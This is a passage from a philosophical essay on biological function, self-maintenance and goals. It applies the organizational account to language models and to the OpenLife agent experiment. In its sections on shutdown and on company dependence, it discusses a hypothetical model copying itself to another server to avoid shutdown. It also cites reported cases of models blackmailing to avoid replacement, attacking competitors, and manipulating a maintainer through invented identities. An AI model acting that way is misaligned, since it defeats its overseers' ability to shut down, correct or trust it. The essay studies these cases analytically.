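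Even a successful edit of the map would leave a problem with direction of fit. A state that records where the goal square is should fit the grid, so it is more like the thermometer than the dial. The model would probably need the same record to avoid the square. To find the goal itself, a researcher could change only the instructions, asking the model to go to the square, avoid it, or just describe the grid. A state that changes with the instructions might represent the goal, while any state that stays the same is probably part of the map.

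The researcher could then edit that state to specify another square, without changing the map. If the state represents a goal, the model should find a sensible route around walls to the new square from wherever it is, and should still give the old square's location correctly. Moving the agent should change the map but not the goal. A stored list of moves would fail these tests, as would a rule of thumb like the spider's.

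According to teleosemantics, the state's history also matters. Training need not have favoured going to this particular square. The new state would still have a derived function if training favoured the mechanism that turns instructions into such states because that mechanism got the model to the places people asked for. Reaching the wrong square would then count as a failure.

These tests could also help explain an odd result from Arghal and colleagues. When they put a key in a grid with no door, the model still collected it in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If a researcher edited the state that specifies the goal square and the detours to the key continued, something else must be causing them, perhaps a second goal or just a habit of moving towards keys.

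## Functions as contributions to self-maintenance

Teleosemantics and the selected-effect theory of function both rely on a history of selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon preferred to define function by the work an organism does to keep itself from breaking down. The best-developed theory of this kind is the *organizational account*, on which a part's function is its contribution to a system that maintains itself and, in doing so, maintains the part. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps keep the animal alive, and the living animal maintains its heart.

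### Convection cells and candle flames

Some lifeless things also help to maintain themselves. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start with a layer of liquid heated from below. While the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, the liquid shows no pattern. Once the temperature difference passes a threshold, billions of molecules begin to move together in hexagonal convection cells, each turning in the opposite direction to its neighbours. The molecules' movements make up the cell, and the cell determines which way each molecule circulates.

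A candle flame maintains several of the conditions it needs to burn, though it didn't make the candle. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax and keeps the vapour hot enough to burn. The hot gas rises, carrying away waste and pulling in fresh oxygen.

This is an important difference between the flame and the marble in the bowl, which was a problem for Nagel's account. A flame goes out if it stops vaporising wax, whereas the marble would still be a marble if it got stuck halfway up the side.

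Even so, nobody thinks that the parts of a flame have functions. Mossio and colleagues explain this by saying that a flame's ingredients all combine into one structure, which does all the maintaining. A living cell makes several structures with different jobs, a feature they call *organizational differentiation*. For example, the cell's membrane keeps chemicals at the right concentrations, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which break down quickly and need constant replacement.

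A candle flame may have differentiated parts, since its dark inner zone of wax vapour and the hot outer zone where the vapour meets the air contribute differently to the burning. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, set a stricter test, requiring the system to contain several structures that depend on one another and direct the processes around them. They think a flame contains only one such structure.

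### The three conditions

According to Mossio and colleagues, a trait has a function if and only if

1. it contributes to maintaining the organization of the system it belongs to,
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
3. the system is organizationally differentiated.

The heart meets all three. Its pumping carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body grows and repairs the heart. The body also produces many other structures, such as lungs and kidneys, that help maintain it in other ways.

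The second condition separates functional things from merely useful ones. A person needs oxygen, food and gravity, but her body doesn't produce them, so they have no function in this sense.

The first condition can hold in two ways. No human body can keep itself alive without pumping blood. Blind people survive without seeing, but a sighted person relies on sight to find food and get around, and would have to find another way if her eyes failed. Mossio and colleagues call each such way of staying alive a *regime of self-maintenance*, and they count a trait as functional if the system's present regime requires it.

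Mossio and colleagues apply the same idea to noses and spectacles. In the most basic regime, the nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air. In a more complex regime that includes opticians, holding up spectacles becomes a secondary function. The sound of the heartbeat can likewise have the secondary function of helping doctors with a diagnosis. Most philosophers would call both effects accidents, so the account does worse than selected-effect theories at singling out one function. It can still rank functions as primary or secondary, although Mossio and colleagues admit that which regime counts as basic depends on the context.

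### Constraints and closure

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, make the idea of mutual dependence more exact. They first define a *constraint*. A structure is a constraint on a process, at a given time scale, if

- the process goes differently because of the structure, and
- the features of the structure that make this difference stay the same while the process takes place.

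Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse. Carrying it leaves their shape unchanged. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly as it binds to the other molecules, but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction.

The heart seems to break the second rule, because it gives energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio answer that this energy comes from chemical fuel in the heart's muscle cells. The fuel is part of the process, while the constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns the fuel's energy into a coordinated squeeze and stays the same after each beat.

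Over longer periods, constraints wear out. One constraint *depends* on another if the second acts on a process that produces or repairs the features the first needs. For example, enzymes depend on ribosomes, the cell structures that assemble them. A set of constraints has *closure* if each member depends directly on another member and has another that depends on it, and the set does not divide into two separate closed sets.

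An invented and much simplified cell can show how this works:

- Its ribosomes build an enzyme.
- The enzyme adds new fats to the membrane.
- The membrane keeps in the materials from which new ribosomes form.

If the enzyme stopped working, the membrane would begin to leak. The materials would escape, no new ribosomes would form, and soon nothing could replace the enzyme. These three constraints have closure, so on this account they have functions.

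Suppose the cell lives beside a crack in a rock that channels food towards it. The cell depends on the crack but does nothing to maintain it, so the crack is useful but has no function. Suppose the cell also deposits a crust that deflects grains of sand. The cell produces the crust, but nothing in the cell depends on it, so the crust has no function either. An abstract network in Montévil and Mossio's paper has the same structure, with only three of its five constraints forming a closed loop.

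They also show that such a loop must mix fast and slow processes. Suppose the ribosomes take 1 minute to do their work, the enzyme 30 and the membrane 10. The time needed to produce each part is then the working time of the part before it in the loop:

| Part | Minutes it takes to act | Minutes it takes to produce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Enzyme | 30 | 1 | +29 |
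| Membrane | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The differences add up to zero because each time value appears once in each column. Unless all the times are equal, at least one difference is positive and at least one is negative. So the parts of a closed system can't all outlast what they support. At least one fast process has to keep renewing a part that does slow work. For example, the body makes the enzyme alkaline phosphatase much faster than the enzyme helps bones harden.

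Closure requires constraints that help maintain one another, which a cycle can lack. In the water cycle, seawater becomes cloud, then rain, then a river, and then seawater again, but the water doesn't maintain the constraints on this cycle, such as the shape of the land and the heat of the sun. Organisms have closure, but they still have to take in matter and energy from their surroundings.

### Goals and standards without evolution

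Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that closure is enough to give an organism a goal, without any appeal to its ancestry. The goal is to maintain the conditions of its existence that its own activity affects. An organism's goal is therefore its own continued existence, whereas a knife's purpose is to cut, and people gave it that purpose.

This avoids backwards causation. This morning's heartbeats helped keep the body alive, and the living body kept the heart in repair, so those heartbeats help explain why the heart still exists this afternoon.

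The account also derives a standard for function from these conditions of existence. An organism has to do certain things to continue existing, and each part has to do its share. The account therefore correctly counts Nagel's diseased kidneys as malfunctioning, even if they reliably hold the blood at 93% water, because they aren't doing their share to keep the animal alive.

A part malfunctions when the organism still produces it but it no longer makes its contribution. Explaining why that contribution is still the part's function is harder. If a woman adapts to blindness, her new regime of self-maintenance no longer needs her eyes, so they are not defective by the standard of that regime. Mossio and colleagues therefore define malfunction relative to a class of systems. Her eyes are defective because she belongs to a class, human beings, in which one regime depends on sight.

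But then the account needs a reason to class the blind woman with sighted people rather than with blind cave fish. Common descent would provide one, but it would bring back the history that the account was supposed to avoid. Mossio and colleagues use shared processes and constraints instead. This works well for blindness because the woman's body is otherwise very similar to a sighted person's. It would be harder to apply to an organism unlike any other.

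The account differs from selected-effect theories most clearly when a trait's effects have just changed. A mutation that helps an animal stay alive can give a trait a function the first time it occurs. A trait that no longer helps any member of the class loses its function just as quickly, even if selection favoured it for a million years.

In *Biological Organization*, Bich thinks that closure alone gives organisms only a minimal kind of goal, since their parts might run continuously and happen to keep the whole alive. Real organisms also regulate what their parts do. The bacterium *Synechococcus*, for example, gets energy from light and converts nitrogen into a form it can use. Capturing light releases oxygen, which poisons an enzyme needed to convert nitrogen. An internal clock therefore switches genes on and off so that the bacterium captures light by day and converts nitrogen at night.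 Bich argues that an organism operates teleologically in a fuller sense when it selects among its activities in this way, according to its own state and its surroundings.

Even when it includes regulation, the account explains functions better than it explains particular goals. It implies that plankton have the goal of continuing to exist, but not that they have the goal of reaching dim water.

### Panic attacks and gas leaks

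Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that the account counts too many things as functions, and that three attempts to make it stricter have failed. One of his examples is panic disorder, in which an attack leaves a person more nervous and so makes another attack more likely. The disorder therefore contributes to its own persistence within a complex, organized system, but it is a standard example of dysfunction. Garson also uses the example of a gas leak that knocks out anyone who tries to fix it, which is much like Boorse's broken hose.

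Bich replies that panic disorder is a cycle but lacks closure. One attack makes the next more likely, but the attacks do not produce the nerves and glands that make them possible. The gas leak also lacks closure, because the escaping gas does not produce the pipes. Montévil and Mossio add a rule that excludes many smaller loops. If a set of mutually dependent constraints belongs to a larger closed system, only the larger system has closure. Panic attacks should then be judged by what they do for the whole person, and they usually do nothing to keep her alive.

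This answers the gas leak case well, but panic disorder is more difficult. In discussing eyes, Mossio and colleagues allow a trait to contribute to an organization that would not exist without it, even if the person could live in another way. Someone with panic disorder may arrange her whole life around avoiding attacks, and that way of living would not exist without them. To exclude the attacks, the account has to require that a trait help its bearer stay alive within her present regime, not just make the regime what it is. Eyes pass this test because they help her find food. The requirement seems reasonable, but it relies more on the idea of benefit than the description in terms of closed loops suggests.

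Tumours raise a similar problem. Many release signals that make blood vessels grow towards them and feed them. Saborido and colleagues say, correctly, that a cancerous growth has no function because it does not help to maintain the patient. But the tumour might itself be a self-maintaining system that depends on the patient as a tapeworm does. The new vessels would then have a function for the tumour but not for the patient. A doctor could accept this, since doctors already think a tapeworm's hooks are for holding on to the gut.

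Defenders of closure can also avoid answering such cases one by one by treating it as a framework for building models rather than a definition of function. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. On this proposal, closure is imprecise so that it can cover every organism, and researchers add the details when they apply it. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, with colleagues, did this in a model of breast tissue, in which cells rearrange the fibres around them and the fibres in turn affect other cells. An odd case like the gas leak would then be no more damaging to closure than friction is to a physicist's model of a frictionless surface.

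Montévil and Mossio's words partly support this reading. They call their description general and schematic, and hope that others will use it to develop models. But they also claim that constraints with closure *are* biological functions. The modelling proposal doesn't support that claim, because a model can help researchers understand how tissue grows without settling whether a panic attack has a function.

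### Traits that serve the next generation

A man's body produces sperm, but they don't keep him alive. They contribute to the existence of his child, whose body did not produce them. So they meet only the second condition in the father and only the first in the child. Eggs, mating displays and milk raise the same difficulty.

Supporters of the account have tried several solutions. Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin each defined a function as an effect that helps to bring about more of the same trait, whether in the same organism or a new one. Craig Delancey objected that these two cases involve different relations. A pumping heart keeps itself in existence, while sperm help to bring about other sperm in another body a generation later. He proposed a separate definition of function for each relation.

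Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard kept a single definition of function by treating a species as a self-maintaining system to which reproductive traits contribute. Mossio and colleagues at first suggested something similar. But Delancey pointed out that a species lacks the clear boundaries of an organism, and it is hard to see how its internal organization makes it one thing.

Saborido and colleagues propose that a parent and its offspring together form one self-maintaining organization. They note that an organism replaces its materials throughout its life and may change shape completely as it develops. We still call it the same system because each stage passes its organization to the next through a continuous material connection. Reproduction also passes on organization this way, since part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring. Over a long enough period, then, sperm help to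 maintain the same organization that produced them. Saborido and colleagues see the choice between looking at one organism and looking at two generations as only a matter of scale.

Whether the Pacific salmon's journey upriver counts as self-maintenance depends on how much we include in the system. The salmon stops eating on the way and dies soon after it spawns. The journey destroys the conditions that were supposed to be its goal if we consider only the individual fish, but it maintains the organization if we include its young. Saborido and colleagues let the choice depend on what we want to explain, and Cummins's critics objected to the same feature in his account.

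If a material connection makes parent and offspring one system, it is also unclear where that system ends. The same kind of connection links the offspring to its own offspring, and links them all to every other living thing through a common ancestor, so all life on Earth might count as a single self-maintaining organization. Delancey's two definitions are less elegant, but they avoid this result.

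### Whether the account is etiological after all

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that any plausible solution to the problem of reproductive traits turns the organizational account into an etiological one. A man's sperm exist partly because his father's sperm fertilised an egg. If that is why they have a function, the function depends on what earlier sperm did, as Millikan and Neander had already said.

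In a reply published the same year, Mossio and Saborido argued that Artiga and Martínez had taken the relevant system to be the lineage. They argued that closure is a pattern of dependence that we describe without reference to the order of events, and that a trait has its function because of its place in this pattern, not because of what its predecessors did.

The misunderstanding, if it is one, is understandable. The 2011 paper calls parent and offspring a minimal lineage, and relies on the parent having passed its organization to the offspring. The 2009 paper also notes that its definition fits Wright's formula, since the heart is there because it pumps blood. Even for a single animal, the second condition seems to refer to the past, because it requires the organism to have produced the trait.

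Swampman helps show how much history the account needs. His heart keeps him alive from its first beat, but his body did not produce it. If the second condition requires his body to have maintained the heart already, the heart gets its function once the body has begun to supply and repair it. If it requires only that his body be organized to maintain the heart, the heart has its function from the start. The first reading makes the account weakly etiological, since the function depends on a little of the heart's causal past. Neither reading requires ancestors or selection. On either one, a physiologist could discover what Swampman's heart is for by Harvey's method, studying how the heart and the rest of the body depend on each other.

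## Whether artificial systems can maintain themselves

The organizational account sets three conditions for a part to have a function: the part helps to maintain the system, the system helps to maintain the part, and the system's other parts contribute in different ways. These conditions don't require ancestors or living matter, so the parts of a machine could in principle have functions.

### A deployed language model

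For a language model that a company has finished training and now runs for its customers, the first condition requires a component such as an attention head to help keep the model in existence. The head helps produce answers, but the answers don't preserve the weights. If the model answered every question wrongly for a year, its weights would remain the same unless the company withdrew the model.

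The second condition requires the model to help maintain the head. A copy of the weights on a hard drive can last for years with the power off. In a chip's working memory, the electric charges that store the weights leak away, so circuits have to restore them many times a second. But the circuits do this for whatever the memory contains, and nothing the model computes affects how they do it. When a chip fails, technicians replace it and load another copy.

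*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin et al., 2026) proposes measuring this contrast as the rate at which a system loses information without its energy supply, minus the rate with it. A hard drive scores about zero because it loses almost no information either way.

The third condition fails as well. The parts of a network do different jobs, but none of these jobs maintains the network.

Training comes closer to self-maintenance, because gradients restore useful weights that weight decay would otherwise shrink. Suppose one circuit recognises names and another uses its output to predict the next word. If either stopped working, the other would no longer lower the loss, so weight decay would shrink it too. Each circuit so helps maintain the other, which is arguably a small case of closure. The training code and data come from outside, but a cell also depends on outside food and surroundings.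 A defender of the account could object that a programmer added the decay and could remove it by changing one number. In any case, the circuits stop maintaining each other when training ends.

### An agent that pays for its own servers

Suppose an agent built on a language model works as a freelance programmer and rents the servers it runs on. If it stops paying, the provider deletes it. One part of the agent finds customers, another writes code and a third pays the bills. All three help keep the agent running, so the first and third conditions seem to hold.

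The second is doubtful, because the provider's staff do all the repairs. Paying other people for help can't by itself disqualify the agent, since people pay farmers and opticians. But a person's body turns the food she buys into muscle and bone, while the agent's money doesn't become part of the agent. If the agent stops paying, the servers still work and go to another customer, so the payments maintain only its permission to use them.

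A richer agent might own its data centre, hire technicians and tell them which chips to replace. It would still depend on chip factories and power stations, but animals also depend on plants for oxygen. This agent would meet the second condition fairly well for its hardware. Its weights would remain an exception, because a copy stored elsewhere would survive the agent's bankruptcy.

### What the OpenLife agents did

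*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make agents earn the money they needed to keep running. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks, each using an existing language model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model starts every session without memory, so each agent kept a store of memories and some files about how to act and who it was. The agent read these files in each session and could rewrite them for the next. The agents could also post online, write programs and take payments. Every use of the model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent with nothing left counted as dead.

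No agent earned enough to keep going before the starting balance of $600 ran out. The researchers then introduced an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own, and it was equal to eight hours of the allowance.

The team also studied about 10,500 chat messages, and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages were rare at first but later became the majority. However, the steep rise came after the researchers told the agents they were artificial life and deleted a default instruction that began "You have no independent goals". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these changes from behaviour that emerged by itself.

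The budget was real, since running the models cost money. But a budget of zero meant death only because the researchers had made that rule, and they changed it when the money ran out. No one can change the fact that an animal dies without oxygen. People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. The researchers do not claim that the system achieved closure or *autopoiesis*, the self-production characteristic of living things.

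The files are the best evidence of self-maintenance. Early on, sami woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its self-description file as a greeting to the next self who would wake. The files shape each session, which then rewrites them. But a file would last just as well if no session rewrote it, and neither the files nor the sessions produce the language model. So the agents were mostly managing a score that people had tied to the agents' survival.

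The agents failed to earn a living partly because online phone checks and tests for human users shut them out. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model good at solving the problems people give it is markedly worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it persist. Better agents may overcome both difficulties, and would then be like the imagined programmer that rents its own servers.

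### Avoiding shutdown

A system can try to stay in existence without maintaining itself. Suppose a coding model learns that somebody will shut it down before it finishes repairing a program, so it copies itself to another server to complete the repair. Its weights would have lasted without this activity if everybody had left them alone. A bacterium, by contrast, constantly depends on its own chemistry to hold together, but it needs no idea of death or plan to avoid it.

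Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their survival ahead of their tasks, and even attacked competitors. They also cite an Anthropic report of models using blackmail to avoid replacement, and suggest that a disposition towards self-maintenance may already be latent in such models. But these results concern self-preservation, which is about what a system tries to do, whereas self-maintenance is about what its existence depends on.

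To find out why a model avoids shutdown, an experimenter could make shutdown useful for the model's task. Suppose the model is repairing a program that will start working only once the model has stopped running. A model that avoided shutdown only to complete the repair should now accept being switched off. If it still resists, continuing to run may be one of its goals, or it may be imitating characters who value their own survival. Neither explanation would show that the model maintains itself. Today's models don't maintain themselves, but that is no reason to expect them to accept shutdown.

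### Jaeger's argument

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that artificial "agents" only imitate agency because they do not build themselves. His argument has five main premises:

1. An agent must be able to set its own goals.
2. This ability comes from self-manufacture. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal.
3. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, because people supply its instructions, its data and the target it has to optimize.
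4. Software cannot make the hardware it runs on. In a cell, by contrast, the machinery that reads the genes consists partly of proteins that the genes encode.
5. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and they must work out what is relevant. Algorithms live in a "small world", where the data and rules already define every problem.

The first premise is doubtful because we often pursue goals that someone else has chosen. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge is an agent, even though his general set the goal. Jaeger could answer that the soldier can refuse, but this shows only that the soldier has other goals too. Holding the bridge can still be one of them.

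Salmon pose a problem for the second premise. Swimming upriver to spawn does not keep a salmon alive, yet spawning is as much its own goal as eating is. Jaeger treats such sacrifices as exceptions that benefit offspring or relatives, but that explains the goal by natural selection rather than by the salmon's manufacture of itself. He also accepts that selection often produces the behaviour by which organisms survive. If a goal can be an organism's own even though selection produced it, we need a further reason to deny that a goal produced by training can be a network's own.

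The CoinRun agent bears on the third premise because people supplied its reward and levels, but nobody gave it the goal of running right. Jaeger can fairly reply that the agent didn't choose this goal either, and that nothing bad happened to it when it missed the coin. His premise would then be about what makes success good for a system rather than where its goals come from.

The fourth premise describes present computers accurately. Jaeger himself says an algorithm would overcome this limitation if it generated its own hardware according to its own goals. He thinks this is very distant, if it is possible at all, but an automated factory that made and repaired its own chips and robots would be a large step towards it.

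He adds that an algorithm uses no energy to persist, and that people can store it and reload it indefinitely. But people can also freeze a human embryo for years, and it may grow into a healthy child after it is thawed. So something can survive a pause and still be an organism. Unlike the algorithm, though, a thawed embryo has to maintain itself or die.

Some defenders of computers have looked for closure in existing machines. *Conscious Enactive Computation* (Estrada, 2018) discusses an argument by Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst about the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. What the machine writes affects what it later reads, so the machine and tape form a loop, like a thermostat and the house it heats. Estrada objects that thermostats and houses do not build themselves. He proposes looking for closed paths, in which a system passes through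 a series of states and returns to an earlier one. His example is water that freezes and then thaws, so this criterion is as permissive as the one that admitted the marble.

Jaeger admits that a computer can simulate closure, though he argues that such a simulation must be incomplete.

The fifth premise has held up least well. The OpenLife agents received no fixed task and had to deal with scams, misleading messages and strangers' requests. After one of them ran a command using a password-like key from an unsolicited email, they began recording how much they trusted each contact. Jaeger could object that everything still reached the agents as tokens in a fixed format, but a bacterium also detects the world through a limited set of receptors, and he thinks it lives in a large world.

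Jaeger also concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely. This wouldn't follow even if machines had no goals of their own, because a system can be very capable at pursuing someone else's goals. The model that invented several identities to manipulate a software maintainer did so without having manufactured itself.

### Habits that sustain themselves

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to use habits to explain how the general goal of self-maintenance leads to an animal's particular goals. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. The more often an animal performs a habit, the stronger the nerves and muscles behind it become, and the more likely the animal is to perform it again.

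Some researchers think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. In their view, a subject needs a web of habits that depend on one another, as reaching into the fridge depends on walking to it and standing upright. The subject's overall goal is to maintain this web, and its particular goals are temporary states that draw behaviour towards them and help maintain the web.

Barandiaran and Rama point out that a goal can't just be whatever state a system ends up in, because then no animal could fail, and every animal's ultimate goal would be to die. They therefore require goal-directed behaviour to begin with a goal, adjust to disturbances and obstacles, and end in an appropriate way. For example, someone who wants ginger ale at a party might try the fridge, then a shop, then a café. She stops looking and goes back to the party if she finds some, and might choose another drink if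 she doesn't.

The main example is an error that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A again. On this account, the habit of reaching for A has overcome the memory of seeing the toy at B. Just after such a failure, infants look at other people more, which suggests they had expected to find the toy.

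Barandiaran and Rama write that when a machine fails to meet its designers' goals, the failure typically has no consequences for the machine. But failure can now change how some machines behave. A coding model whose repair fails can try another method, or give up and report the problem. It can therefore meet most of the requirements for how behaviour should begin, adjust and end. However, it lacks a network of habits that lasts only because the model keeps performing them.

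An engineer could build a robot whose habits are maintained by being performed. Suppose each habit has a strength that determines how likely the robot is to perform it. The strength falls by 10% every day and rises by 0.2 with each performance. If the robot performs a habit once a day, its strength settles at 2, where the daily loss and gain are both 0.2. If the robot stops performing it, the strength falls below 1 within a week. Habits could also support one another, for example if one took the robot to its charger and the others used the battery.

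A released language model with frozen weights doesn't strengthen a habit by using it. But within one conversation, it can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next more likely. This is a good example of a parasitic habit. The OpenLife agents may have had the beginnings of a web of habits. One of them, Sami, wrote essays, and its memories of writing shaped the file that described who it was. In later sessions, it read the file and wrote more.

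The robot's habits would fade only because the engineer had chosen a loss of 10% instead of zero, whereas muscles weaken no matter what anyone decides. Barandiaran and Rama also hold that an animal's habits depend on a living body and contribute to it, so they would probably not accept the robot. But with the rule in place, the robot's habits would last because it performed them, and they could give it particular goals. We can't tell from a rule for updating numbers whether failing to reach those goals would be *bad* for the robot.

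### Self-maintenance in other materials

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, offer a general theory of agency that separates four conditions:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the constraints it needs to continue, while taking in matter and energy.
- *Goal-directedness*: its organization steers it towards conditions in which it can survive.
- *Agency*: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation, using an internal structure that it produces and revises itself.
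- *Open-endedness*: it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

A thermostat isn't an agent on this theory because its designers decided what it would measure and control. Current AI systems aren't agents either, for a similar reason. They can become very skilled without producing the structures that interpret their inputs and without having their own survival to protect. But López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think this has to be true of all artificial systems. They use the word "neomachine" for a constructed system that partly produces and revises its own ways of sensing and acting.

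Polymer vesicles and xenobots are borderline cases of artificial systems that maintain themselves. Chemists have made polymer vesicles, tiny synthetic compartments, that grow and reproduce, but these show no clear sign of anticipating anything. Xenobots, small moving structures that researchers build from living cells, are better candidates, although their cells were already maintaining themselves before anyone assembled them.

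Dusty plasmas consist of electrically charged grains in an ionised gas. They contain no living material, but the grains can form long-lived helices. Hinrichs and colleagues explain that the flow of charged particles creates attractions that hold the grains together, while the helix channels the flow. If the flow stops, the grains repel one another and the helix dissolves at once. A computer simulation of the same plasma can be paused for a year without losing anything, a difference that Hinrichs and colleagues consider decisive.

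Unlike stored weights, the helix depends on a continuing process. But laboratory plasmas need a voltage that people supply, so the helix is not much closer to independence than a candle flame. The evidence from measurement is also weak. Hinrichs and colleagues tested their measures on a convection pattern driven from outside and a chemical pattern that maintains itself. Two of the three measures differed in the opposite direction from what the researchers predicted, and the measure of closure barely differed, at 0.948 and 0.988, so they do not claim to have measured a difference in closure.

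### A model and the people who run it

Perhaps a language model fails the three conditions only because we are looking at too small a system. Customers pay to use the model, the company spends the money on electricity and engineers, and the engineers keep the model running.

One of the measures that López-Díaz and Gershenson propose is the share of a system's "interpreters" (the structures that turn signals into consequences) that the system itself maintains, weighted by importance. The score depends heavily on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose an agent's language model has a weight of 6, its messaging and payment software 3, and its memory files 1. If the agent maintains only the files, its score is 1/10. If we count the engineers who maintain the rest as part of the system, the score rises to 1, although the agent has not changed. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore tell researchers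 to declare a boundary first and to record whatever comes from outside it.

The company and its model together meet the three conditions reasonably well. The model helps to keep the company in business, the company maintains the model, and the company's engineers, sales staff and computers contribute in different ways. So on the organizational account, the model has the function of helping to keep the company going. That doesn't imply that the model has this as a *goal*, any more than a heart has the goal of keeping an animal alive, and the company is a more plausible candidate for having the goal of continuing to exist.

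The boundary around the company is still hard to defend. The company's payments also help to maintain chipmakers and power stations, which it needs as much as it needs its engineers. If we include them, the system soon takes in most of the economy. The company itself would then lack closure under Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the larger of two nested systems has it. Employees also differ from organs because they can resign and work elsewhere.

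López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend interrupting one part of a system to see whether the rest restores it. If someone deleted a current model, its engineers would load a backup or train a successor. If all the engineers left, the model would probably run until the first serious fault. The model therefore depends on the engineers much more than they depend on it, though the difference would shrink if models took over more of the repairs.

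Masumori and colleagues suggest that dependence could make autonomous agents safer, because an agent that needs people, platforms and other agents in order to persist has to remain compatible with them. They had not seen their agents seize resources or try to escape containment, but this is weak evidence because they were monitoring the agents and could stop any of them. The argument also holds only while the agent needs these people. Companies can retire a model and stay in business, and a model that resisted retirement would be preserving itself at the expense of the system that maintains it.

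## Whether natural selection or a training run aims at anything

A process can produce something with a goal without having one itself. People often write that evolution strives for fitness or that training tries to lower the loss, but these claims need their own evidence, separate from any evidence that the resulting organism or network has a goal.

Okasha thinks Darwin's theory forces us to give up the idea that evolution is goal-directed, but not the idea that organisms are. Most biologists agree. Before they understood inheritance, some believed in *orthogenesis*, an inner drive that pushed each lineage in a fixed direction. Natural selection needs no such drive. Mutations don't occur because they will be useful, and selection depends on how well the existing variants are doing now. Evolution has no endpoint that a species fails to reach when it dies out. *Carving teleology at its joints*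 (Beni and Friston 2024) recalls that Mayr held the same view in 1961. He thought a migrating bird could act purposefully because it had a program, but a historical process could not.

Evolution might still seem to have a goal if selection always increased fitness. Whether it does is partly a question of mathematics.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

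Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its number of offspring, and Δ*z* is its offspring's average value minus its own. A bar means an average over the population. The first term is large when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures how offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to larger families.

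Suppose half the snails in a pond have shells 1 cm long and leave one offspring each, while the other half have shells 3 cm long and leave three. They reproduce without mating, and every offspring's shell is 0.1 cm shorter than its parent's. The average shell length (*z*) is 2 cm, and the average number of offspring (*w*) is 2. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages, or 5 − 4 = 1. Dividing it by the average number of offspring gives a first term of 0.5. The second term is −0.1, so the average shell length rises by 0.4 cm, to 2.4 cm.

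The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it also applies to things that aren't alive. If waves carry the small pebbles off a beach and wear down the rest, the first term covers the loss of the small pebbles and the second covers the wear. The beach isn't aiming at large pebbles, so a process can fit the equation without having an aim.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the equation to bring natural selection and gradient descent under one formula:

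Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* stands for the traits or weights, and *f* is the slope of performance. *M* scales the movement in each direction. In natural selection it measures the variation in the population, as *G* does in Lande's equation, while in plain gradient descent the scaling is the same in every direction. The bias *b* includes momentum, which carries earlier movement forward, and *ξ* is random noise.

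Frank presents this as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The structure is useful for comparing algorithms, but two processes that share it may have different aims or none.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The biologist Ronald Fisher had published a bolder result in 1930. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" was that the rate of increase in fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation in fitness that we can predict by adding up the average effects of individual genes. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that fitness can't fall. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

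We can use the snails as an example again, now taking fitness itself as the trait. Half have a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 3, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. In the version for separate generations, mean fitness increases by the variance divided by the mean, or 0.5. A quarter of the next generation descends from the less fit snails and three quarters from the fitter ones, so the new mean is 2.5, as predicted.

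But suppose a new parasite also reduces every snail's offspring by one. The mean in the next generation is 1.5, lower than it started. For decades, many biologists concluded that the theorem held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that they had misread it. Fisher had divided the change in mean fitness into a part due to selection and a part due to the environment, and his theorem described only the first. With the snails, selection contributes +0.5 and the environment −1.

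Fisher's "environment" included climate, other species, the effects of genes on one another, and changes in how common each gene was. On Price's reading, selection always improves a species' fitness for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Since those conditions keep changing, Price thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise.

Fisher wasn't much interested in the total change. He measured fitness as a rate of population growth, which has to stay near zero in the long run, because otherwise a species would die out or cover the Earth.

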